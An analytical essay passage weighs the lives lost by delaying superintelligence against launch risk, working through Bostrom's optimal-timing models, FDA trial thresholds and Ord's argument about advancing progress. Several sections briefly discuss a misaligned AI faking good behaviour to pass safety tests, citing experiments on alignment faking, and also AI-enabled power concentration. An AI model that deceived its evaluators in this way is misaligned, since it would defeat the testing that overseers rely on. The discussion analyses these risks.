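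Curing two diseases can add more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each alone, as Keyfitz (1977) pointed out in a study of what eradicating cancer would achieve. Abolishing one cause that accounts for a quarter of deaths adds 3.3 years, but abolishing two such causes adds eight, because people who escape the first no longer die of the second. In the United States, cancer was responsible for more lost years of life in 2000 than in 1970, although cancer death rates had fallen. The demographer Canudas-Romo attributes this to the same effect, since fewer people were dying of other causes first.

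Slowing ageing would do much more than abolishing cancer, because it would lower the risk from nearly all the diseases of old age. Suppose a 30-year-old's risk of dying is 0.6 in 1,000 a year and doubles every eight years. Life expectancy is then about 81. If ageing ran a fifth slower, so that the risk doubled every ten years, life expectancy would be about 91. That is three times the gain from abolishing cancer, and the extra years would probably be healthier too. It is unclear whether anyone can slow human ageing that much. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* finds that diseases of old age are now the largest part of the world's disease burden, but cautions that such statistics can't show whether the biology behind those diseases can be changed.

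An optimist about AI therefore has good reason to talk more about ageing than about cancer. The optimistic case for all causes depends on treating ageing, because curing diseases one at a time could not prevent 80% of deaths for long.

### What a cancer cure is worth in money

The economists Murphy and Topel estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans, and a lasting 1% fall in cancer deaths nearly $500 billion.

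The estimate starts from the extra pay people accept for taking risks. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job that raises their yearly chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive $5 million in extra pay. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Murphy and Topel used $6.3 million, as did the American environmental regulator.

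They then spread this sum over the years a person has left to get a value for each year of life. That value peaks at more than $350,000 around age 50 and falls by more than half by 80. These values are well above a typical salary because they include leisure as well as pay, and people get more out of what they buy than it costs them. They then calculated how many more years Americans of each age would live if fewer died of cancer, multiplied those years by their value, and gave later years less weight. They included people not yet born, discounting future births at 3.5% a year.

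At that same rate, having the cure a year later would cost about $1.7 trillion. A cruder calculation gives about $1.1 trillion. Roughly 550,000 Americans died of cancer each year at the time, and Murphy and Topel value the remaining life of a 70-year-old at about $2 million.

At these values, a one-in-five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1% would justify spending $100 billion. Murphy and Topel also quantify the effect that Keyfitz noticed, estimating that falling death rates between 1970 and 2000 made further progress against disease 18% more valuable. In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) value slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy at $38 trillion, and enough to add ten years at $367 trillion.

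But Murphy and Topel did not subtract the cost of treatment from the $50 trillion. Gandjour calculated that if Germany paid for a complete cure at the price it now pays per year of life gained from new cancer drugs, its health spending would more than triple. An AI might find a cure that is cheap to make, in which case the price would depend largely on patents.

People's willingness to pay for a longer life rises with their income. On Murphy and Topel's estimates it rises faster than income does, so a year of life for someone with half the income would count for only about 40% as much. That may be a reasonable way to decide what Americans should spend on research, but it is a poor way to measure the harm of delay worldwide, because most people who die waiting for a cure are much poorer than Americans.

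### The precedent of drug regulation

Drug regulators have had to weigh delay against haste for decades. They can approve a drug that doesn't work or does harm (a type I error), or withhold one that would have helped (a type II error). *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, argues that regulators fear the first error far more because patients who die without a good drug go unnoticed, in an "invisible graveyard".

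Critics of the FDA have tried to count the deaths its delays cause by measuring the "drug lag", which is how much later medicines reach American patients than patients abroad. If a heart drug saves 10,000 lives a year and arrives three years late, 30,000 people die because of the lag. The estimate of the FDA's death toll that Yudkowsky cited is of this kind. The calculation sets the probability in the delay-cost formula to one, because critics make it after they know that the drug works. A regulator has to decide without knowing that, and fewer than one in 20 of the cancer drugs that enter trials succeed. A fair test of whether regulators are too cautious also has to count the bad drugs that a quicker decision would have let through.

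American regulators usually ask for a trial so strict that a useless drug would pass by luck only 2.5% of the time, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated which threshold would do the least expected harm for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times as lenient as the standard. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so by their estimate the standard is too lenient for that disease.

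Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version with the same title. They score the harm from each mistake on a scale where death counts as 1. Missing out on a good drug counts as the harm of the disease itself, which they put at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, based on the deaths and disability each causes. Taking a useless drug counts as 0.07, the average harm from medical treatment. They also count harm from the trial, since some patients take a drug that may not work, and each extra patient delays a good drug for everyone else. They assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then look for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected total harm.

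For pancreatic cancer, the answer was a trial with 1,027 patients in each group and a threshold of 27.9%. Suppose that regulators run trials of this size on 100 useless drugs and 100 that work, each for the same number of patients:

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 19 | 13.8 |
| 27.9% | 28 | 1 | 2.8 |

The total harm is 0.07 for each useless drug approved plus 0.71 for each good drug rejected. The lenient threshold approves 25 more useless drugs than the stricter one but causes about a fifth as much harm, because a dying patient loses much more by going without a drug that works than by taking one that doesn't.

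This result depends heavily on the assumption that the drug has a 50% chance of working. If the chance is 60%, the best threshold rises to 51.2%, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo, so a useless drug would pass about half the time. If the chance is 10%, their formula gives a threshold of about 4%, which is close to the present standard. Assuming a 50% chance is defensible for a drug that has reached phase 3, where about 60% have passed historically, but 50% would be much too high for a drug just entering human trials. A lenient threshold might also tempt companies to submit weaker drugs.

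They also assume that drugs that work have only a weak effect, an eighth the size of the normal variation between patients. If AI designed drugs as strong as Amodei expects, small trials could tell good ones from useless ones even at the strict threshold, and regulators would face much less of a dilemma.

Regulators haven't adopted the idea as a general rule. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first approach the FDA proposed was still to fix the type I error rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) noted with some disappointment.

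### Where the precedent fails

Only the method of this work carries over to AI. Someone who counts only the harm from acting too soon will wait too long, so the calculation should include the people who die waiting. The finding that regulators are too cautious about some deadly cancers doesn't carry over, because it depends on features of drugs that a superintelligence would lack.

People might be unable to withdraw a misaligned superintelligence the way a regulator can withdraw a bad drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite a list of 35 drugs that came off the American market after the FDA had approved them. A bad drug also harms only some people. In the pancreatic cancer example, about 23,000 Americans had the disease, and a useless drug did each of them an average harm of 0.07, on a scale where death is 1. If a launch caused extinction, the harm would be 1 for everybody on Earth, including people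 who never needed a cure. A regulator also sees what a drug does to a thousand volunteers before approving it, but the risk of human extinction can't be tested on a small group first.

In the optimistic case for all causes, a year's delay loses 40 million lives, or about 0.5% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The delay would save more of those people than it lost if it cut launch risk by more than half a percentage point. In the cautious case, a cut of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough.

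## Whether speed is good once alignment and politics are solved

People who say that faster growth in machine intelligence is good can mean at least three things:

- It is good in itself, even if nothing useful comes of it (the intrinsic claim).
- It is good as a means to cures and other benefits, whatever the circumstances (the unconditional claim).
- It is good as a means once people have solved alignment and the political problems (the conditional claim).

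The cancer example supports the conditional claim but not the intrinsic one, because patients care about the date of the cure, not the growth rate that led to it. Someone might still reasonably value knowledge for its own sake, and want to know how cells age even if this didn't extend anyone's life, but deaths from cancer are not evidence for that view.

Andreessen comes close to the unconditional claim, and a milder version is common in the progress movement, a loose network of writers who want faster scientific and economic growth. A participant in Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* describes saved lives as a natural consequence of advancing science, technology and growth. That has largely been true in the circumstances people have lived through so far, but the unconditional claim would also have to hold if a dictator had a monopoly on the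 best AI, or if nobody could control a machine. A system able to design a molecule that kills tumour cells could probably also design one that kills healthy people.

### Moving the curve a year earlier

The usual case for progress has a gap that also affects the claim that speed is good once alignment and politics are solved, even though that claim seems almost too obvious to need an argument. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the gap in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research institute Forethought. He asks what would happen if every kind of progress, moral and political as well as scientific, were a year further along than it would otherwise have been.

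In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve of humanity's quality of life over time, which has generally risen. A cure adds to that area in the years when patients are alive and well because of it, not on the day a laboratory finds it. Ord confirms in the discussion thread *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that he means the curve to track when people enjoy the benefits.

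Advancing progress by a year shifts the whole curve a year to the left. How this changes the area under it depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, humanity loses a year at today's level and gains a year at the end, at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps by leading to a weapon that nobody survives for long, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining anything in return.

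A future of only five years makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end date a year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

With a fixed end date, the total rises by five because a year at level 6 replaces a year at level 1. If the end date also moves earlier, the total falls by one because nothing replaces the year at level 1. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

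The same arithmetic gives the break-even chance for getting ahead. Humanity loses the skipped year for certain and gains an extra final year only if the end date is fixed. So the chance of a fixed end date must be at least today's quality of life divided by that of the extra final year. That is one in six in the table, and it would be one in ten if the final year were ten times as good as this one. For anyone who expects life to get much better, a small chance is therefore enough, although nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance.

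People alive now gain in both versions of the faster future, as long as the end comes after they die. Someone who lives through only the first three years in the table gets 9 instead of 6. The loss falls on whoever would have been alive in year 5. It may not count at all on the person-affecting view if those people would exist under only one of the choices. It counts in full on the impersonal view, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that the number of possible future lives makes safety far more important than speed.

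Ord points out that the evidence that progress has improved people's lives does not show whether it will also shorten humanity's future. He isn't arguing that progress is bad. But his point means that aligned AI is not enough to make the conditional claim true. If aligned systems help someone build a weapon that kills everybody, progress will still have brought humanity's end forward. Speed is sure to be good for later generations only if the proviso covers every such danger that comes with progress, including dangers unrelated to an AI's own aims.

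An aligned superintelligence might instead delay humanity's end by protecting people from weapons and disasters, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped for in 1999. Ord is open to arguments of this kind but thinks someone has to make them. Natural threats to human survival are small, so progress can't reduce them by much, and the larger threats seem to come from progress itself.

### What the political problems include

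In Ord's thought experiment, moral and political progress advance along with technology. AI would probably not advance all three together, and much of what can go wrong politically comes from that mismatch. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject the common view that aligning superintelligence is the only hard problem because an aligned superintelligence could solve the rest. Three of the problems they describe bear directly on the condition that alignment and politics are solved.

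One danger is concentration of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. An army and civil service made up of AI systems aligned with the dictator would do neither, so solving alignment could make tyranny easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. People could not count on a later superintelligence to undo a coup, because those who carried out the coup would control it.

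War is another risk. A country that developed truly effective missile defences could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the defences were ready. New weapons might also be cheap and easy to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion lethal drones the size of large beetles, more than one for each person on Earth, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

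The gains may also be shared unequally. If machines do most of the work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. Gaps between countries could widen even if all of them followed the same growth path. In one of the paper's examples, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leading country is one unit of time ahead of the rest. The leader is then e^(2t+1) times as large as a follower, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. A cure could exist in such a world without reaching most patients, just as the HPV vaccine doesn't reach many girls today.

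Agreements to share power and wealth may also have to be made before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Until then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the proceeds to a one-in-five chance of taking everything, because a fifth of an enormous economy would already pay for most of what a country wants. Once one side has won, it has much less reason to sign.

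Solving the political problems has to mean, at a minimum, that nobody can use AI to seize lasting control, that the benefits reach people who don't own the AI systems, and that states don't go to war over the transition. Requiring all this makes it much more plausible that speed is good once alignment and politics are solved, but it also makes it harder to tell when they have been solved.

### Institutions that work at human speed

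Some people who accept the conditional claim would still prefer a slower pace, though few of them want technology to stand still. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a dispute over a letter calling for a more measured pace of AI development. According to the paper, most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents have in mind, and object only to enormously faster progress.

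MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress will more likely than not happen within a decade, unless people agree to slow down. Amodei forecast a similar compression for biology. To illustrate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and far riskier course. In another version, technology advances at its usual pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

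The main reply is that aligned AI would speed up institutions too. AI advisers could work around the clock to check treaties, predict the effects of laws and broker deals between rivals. Some delays also serve little purpose. A key FDA meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the agency has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

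MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this reply and don't claim that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. But officials would still need time to understand the advice they got and decide whether to trust it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and elections are held on a fixed schedule.

Whether the politics are solved also depends on the pace of change. A government that can cope with one new kind of weapon every ten years may not cope with one every year. Anyone who assumes the politics are solved therefore has to say how fast a change the institutions can handle, and the claim that speed is good under that assumption supports going only that fast.

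MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an earlier start might even make the fastest period of change easier to manage, because improving AI software faster now would leave less room for a sudden burst of improvement later. In principle, an earlier start could therefore suit both cancer patients, who care about when the cure arrives, and institutions, which have to cope with the highest rate of change. But while alignment remains unsolved, it would also leave less time to solve it.

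### Decisions that can't be reversed

People have usually corrected their moral mistakes slowly, often over several generations. That works only if the mistakes can still be corrected. A regime staffed by AI could save a copy of a perfectly loyal system and replace its workforce with new copies at any time, so its values would never have to change. The first countries to settle other star systems might hold that territory indefinitely, because distance would make it easy to defend. If decisions like these came within a few years of each other, whoever happened to be in charge would make them with very little reflection.

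AI could also help with the reflection. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that advanced systems might take a "Socratic" role, asking questions that help people reach better moral decisions for themselves. They might also help rival groups cooperate. The survey cautions that speeding up moral progress may make no lasting difference if the same progress would have come later anyway. It could matter if the progress came before an irreversible decision.

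So the order in which things happen may matter more than the overall pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, for example, an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or at least not without wide approval. Such an agreement would not delay any cancer treatment. The need for reflection is therefore a good reason to postpone particular decisions, but a weaker reason to postpone cures. It becomes a reason to delay the AI itself if the system that finds the cures would also let its owner make the irreversible decisions alone.

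### Agency and purpose

Another worry is that healthy people may have nothing worthwhile left to do. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people who answer public hostility to AI with the promise of a cancer cure misunderstand what the public fears. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Other polls she cites find that Americans would much rather have well-paid jobs than income support. She concludes that people want agency, status and a place in society as well as money. This is plausible, although people might also prefer jobs because they doubt that a government would keep paying income support for decades.

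Teslo, who has a background in biology, considers curing disease a noble mission. But she thinks a vague promise of cures isn't worth a permanent loss of standing for most of humanity. She leaves open whether people face that choice.

Patients would have good reason to object to the comparison. Cancer takes away a person's work and independence well before it kills them, and death ends every purpose they had. People might also repair a loss of purpose by changing how they live or keeping some work for themselves. Teslo's judgement is about a permanent loss, and it is harder to dismiss if the loss would in fact be permanent and would affect billions of people who would not have died young.

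The loss of people's roles is mostly an objection to where AI leads, not to how soon it gets there. If machines eventually do everything better than people, slower progress means the same roles disappear in 2060 instead of 2040. Pace matters mainly for the people who have to adjust. A 50-year-old whose occupation vanishes in two years is much worse off than one whose occupation shrinks gradually as its members retire.

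Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about the world after that adjustment. He distinguishes the loss of paid work, which people could replace with family life and hobbies, from a deeper redundancy in which machines would also be better at raising children and most of the other things that fill a day. He thinks that even then people could enjoy experiences and activities for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. It is unclear whether such goals would satisfy people who want to be needed.

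The proviso that alignment and politics are solved may already cover some of this. According to Reed's interview with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, people may no longer be economically important once machines can produce and consume everything themselves. Developers would then have to make preserving people's political influence and meaningful lives part of what they align AI with. If they succeeded, the objection from purpose would lose most of its force. But the usual meaning of alignment doesn't require this, because a system can do exactly what each user asks while people as a whole gradually hand over everything that gave them influence.

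### Suffering as well as cures

Intelligence has produced a good deal of suffering, although the cancer argument treats it as a remedy. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) points out that better ships enabled the transatlantic slave trade, which carried nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. Modern farming feeds people cheaply but keeps huge numbers of animals in bad conditions. An estimated 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food worldwide in 2012.

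Some researchers worry that the future could contain far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently. A superintelligence might give its worker programs something like pain for the same reason, if such programs can suffer at all. If its designers had taught it to care only about humans, it would have no reason to avoid this. Aligning an AI with the wishes of its developers and users therefore doesn't protect other minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the owners of such programs would also profit from training them to deny that they feel anything.

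A superintelligence with suitable values, however, could prevent almost any of these outcomes. Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful view of human motives, that people are usually lazy rather than cruel. On this view, people tolerate factory farming because it is the cheapest way to make meat, and would stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper, so faster progress would end factory farming sooner. But this works only where the kinder method is also more efficient, and nobody knows how often that will be.

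Animal suffering could reverse Ord's result. He counts advancing progress by a year as a loss if humanity's end also comes a year sooner, which assumes that the skipped year would have been good. Someone who thinks that the suffering on farms outweighs everything good about the present would count skipping that year as a gain. Whether speed is good therefore depends partly on whose suffering counts, and the cancer example can't settle that because all its victims are human.

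### Knowing whether the conditions hold

Even if speed is good once alignment and politics are solved, that gives no guidance to someone who can't tell whether they have been solved. The obvious way to check alignment is to test the system, but a clever enough misaligned system might behave well during the tests so that people would deploy it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake signs of alignment in this way. Good behaviour is still some evidence of alignment, but it becomes weaker as systems get better at recognising and passing tests.

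Political conditions are no easier to check. A company or government may sincerely promise to share its power while it has little to share. The promise isn't really tested until breaking it would have no consequences, and by then it may be too late for anyone to respond. Separate institutions that can inspect AI systems and block their use would be better evidence than a promise, if they were in place beforehand.

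Critics of a pause often ask how anyone would know when to end it. In a discussion of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, one commenter replies that people who keep building more capable systems don't know whether the next step is safe either, and that their only extra evidence is that they are still alive. This overstates the similarity, because developers also learn from studying each new system, including from failures that do limited damage. But the commenter is right that uncertainty about whether alignment and politics are solved doesn't favour speed by default.

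Solving alignment and politics probably takes time as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has proposed a "Plan A" that would replace the race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would use that time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power. If each year of delay led to the same number of extra deaths, postponing superintelligence by a decade would lead to between about 6 million and 400 million extra deaths from all causes.

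## The best launch date for people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the deaths from delay against the risk of launching to find the best launch date for people alive today. He adopts the person-affecting view, so extinction counts only as eight billion deaths. He left the impersonal view for later work.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of death adds up. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence sometimes use, because someone who refuses to play roulette loses nothing. The patient's decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long they would live if it worked, whether a better surgeon is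 on the way, and how likely they are to survive until that surgeon arrives. Bostrom's models include the equivalent factors for launching superintelligence.

Bostrom is right that the alternative isn't safe, since everyone now alive will die sooner or later without some medical breakthrough. But a patient chooses the operation for themselves, and if it fails the rest of humanity carries on. Bostrom leaves the second difference out of his calculations because he adopts the person-affecting view.

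### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

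If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without the launch as long as x is below 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%.

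These figures assume that superintelligence stops ageing. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years of life, which lowers the break-even risk to 33%. According to the life tables, abolishing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy, so a superintelligence that only cured cancer would justify a launch risk of 3/43, or 7%, far below Bostrom's headline number.

### Choosing a date

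A later launch may be safer, so Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. He assumes that launch risk falls by the same fraction each year. If it starts at 50% and the rate of safety progress is 10% a year, it will be 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The average number of years that people can then expect to live is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

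- t is the number of years until the launch.
- m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the launch risk today.
- r is the rate of safety progress as a continuous rate. If launch risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so 10% a year gives r = 0.105.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch and raises the chance that it goes well. Life expectancy is highest at:

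t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The table shows what happens when launch risk starts at 50%. The waits are Bostrom's, and the other columns follow from his formula.

| Safety progress per year | Best wait | Die before launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0% | 50% | 700 years |
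| 10% | 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 9% | 3.4% | 1,231 years |

### When to stop waiting

The formula contains a simpler rule, which comes from asking what one more year of waiting is worth. If launch risk is now p, a year's wait lowers it by roughly r × p. During that year a fraction m₀ of people die, and each of them would have had a 1 − p chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the loss is m₀(1 − p). Everyone else gains an ordinary year of life, which is worth m₁, or 1/1,400 of a successful outcome. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

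rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, waiting another year would improve safety by 1.96 percentage points and give people a year of ordinary life worth 0.07 points. Together these equal the 2.03 points lost to deaths during that year. The starting risk doesn't change this threshold, only how long people wait to reach it.

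A 19% risk is slightly worse than one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Bostrom's patient accepts it because waiting for better odds would be even more dangerous.

The rule also explains why the wait is longest at a middling rate of progress. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If progress is 1% a year, people should launch once the risk is below 69%, so they have no reason to wait. If progress is 50% a year, they should wait until the risk falls to 3.4%, but it halves every year, so this takes less than four years. At 10% a year, waiting is still worthwhile, but the risk falls slowly enough that the wait is long. Waiting is worthwhile only if progress is faster than about 2.3% a year, and the longest wait is 9.6 years, at a rate between 7% and 8%.

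Bostrom's results for other starting risks follow the same pattern:

| Safety progress per year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
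| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The original table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has a column for a 95% risk, which seems to contain a copying error. It gives a wait of 14.3 years at 1% progress, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom first counts a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year, then discounts future years at 3% a year to represent people who care less about what happens later. With the discount, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth about 33, and the 40 years of ordinary life about 18. A successful launch is therefore worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. If launching now and never launching were the only options, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 44%. The willingness to accept very high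 risks therefore comes largely from counting distant centuries in full.

Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. People then have more to gain from a launch and shouldn't wait as long. If the quality of life stays the same, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait in the 10% case from 9.4 years to 11.3. But if life becomes twice as good, the same discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better years to begin sooner.

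Assuming an even better life after the launch has only a limited effect on the best date. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who start with a 50% risk should wait 3.6 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, which would bring it down to 34%. When almost all the value comes after the launch, the best date is the one that gives people the highest chance of living to enjoy it, and a short wait raises that chance.

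The last adjustment is for diminishing marginal utility. Few people would accept a coin toss that killed them if they lost and slightly more than doubled their remaining years if they won. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies of how people trade off length of life. Doubling those years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of surviving before betting their life to double them.

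The table gives the best wait when launch risk starts at 50%. Each row keeps the adjustments in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | 1% progress | 10% progress | 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing marginal utility | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

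These adjustments hardly matter if safety progress is fast, but if it is slow, they determine whether it is best to launch today or wait a generation. People who expect slow progress therefore need to agree on how much the distant future counts before they can settle the date.

### A short pause at the end

Launch risk will probably fall unevenly. Until developers have built a superintelligent system, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, one before the system is ready and one between then and its launch. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months of the second phase, fast for about another year, and slower after that because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

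Bostrom sums up the best plan in this model as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It usually includes a pause of a few months or years after the system is ready. It often also includes reaching that point sooner, because a month of safety research achieves more once researchers have the real system.

An example, which is not in his paper, shows how much the pause matters. Suppose a system would normally be ready in four years. The risk from launching it falls by 10% a year until then, and is 40% on the day it is ready. The risk then falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, and 10% a year after that. After the first 15 months, it is 11%. By the stopping rule, developers should launch at that point, because when risk is falling by 10% a year, any risk below 19% is low enough.

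Now suppose developers could have the system ready today by skipping the four years. The launch risk would be 61%, or 17% after the same pause. Life expectancy under each plan, counting years of life only, is:

| | Pause of 15 months | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in four years | 1,095 years | 764 years |
| Ready today | 1,126 years | 546 years |

Hurrying now gains 31 years if the later pause happens and loses about 217 years if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if people can be at least 87.5% sure of the pause. Bostrom thinks the pause is easier to control than when the technology arrives, because company leaders or governments could decide on it at the time. He also says a developer's lead over its rivals is currently a few months at most, which would rule out a 15-month pause unless the rivals agreed to stop too.

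### Launching on evidence

In Bostrom's final model, people no longer know the launch risk. When the system is ready, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work cuts the true risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its current risk.

By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40%. If the system passes, researchers should lower their estimate to 24%, and if it fails, they should raise it to 64%. Tests like these are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that this does better than any fixed date, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

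The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. If a misaligned system could fake good behaviour, passing the tests would lead researchers to launch it sooner, even though the results should not have affected their decision.

### How many people die each year

Bostrom's main reason for hurrying is that people die during the wait, so the death rate matters a great deal. He cites 170,000 deaths a day, which amounts to 0.76% of the world's population each year, but his model uses 2.5%, more than three times as high.

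The 2.5% comes from assuming that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of dying each year. But people mostly die in old age, and much of the world's population is young. Bostrom's rate therefore gets the average remaining lifespan roughly right but implies far too many deaths in the next decade or two. On the mortality curve used earlier, where the risk of dying doubles every eight years, 2.5% is the annual risk for a 73-year-old.

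The following calculations are not Bostrom's. They put 0.76% into his basic formula in place of 2.5% and leave everything else alone:

| Launch risk today | Safety progress per year | Wait with a 2.5% death rate | Wait with 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 25 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

In the first row, people would launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The correction is smaller, but still large, in the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, where the wait rises from 6.7 years to 11 if the risk starts at 50% and progress is 10%.

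A constant death rate of 0.76% is too low in the long run, however, because it would give people an average of 132 more years to live. The rate among those now alive will rise as they age, and the stopping rule depends on the rate at the time of the launch. If it had reached 1% by then, the wait in the first row would be about eight and a half years instead of 11. Ageing shortens the corrected wait but can't bring it back to eight months, because the death rate would have to reach 2.5% within the year.

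The best date also varies greatly with age. On the same mortality curve, with a launch risk of 20% and 10% progress, a 30-year-old would live longest on average if the launch came in about 20 years, a 50-year-old if it came in about ten, and a 73-year-old if it came in about five months. Bostrom notes that old people should generally prefer an earlier date, and he argues that prioritizing the worst off would bring the date forward. But he doesn't model the death rate rising with age. Most discussion of his paper has been about its ethics, and the critics considered below don't raise this problem either.

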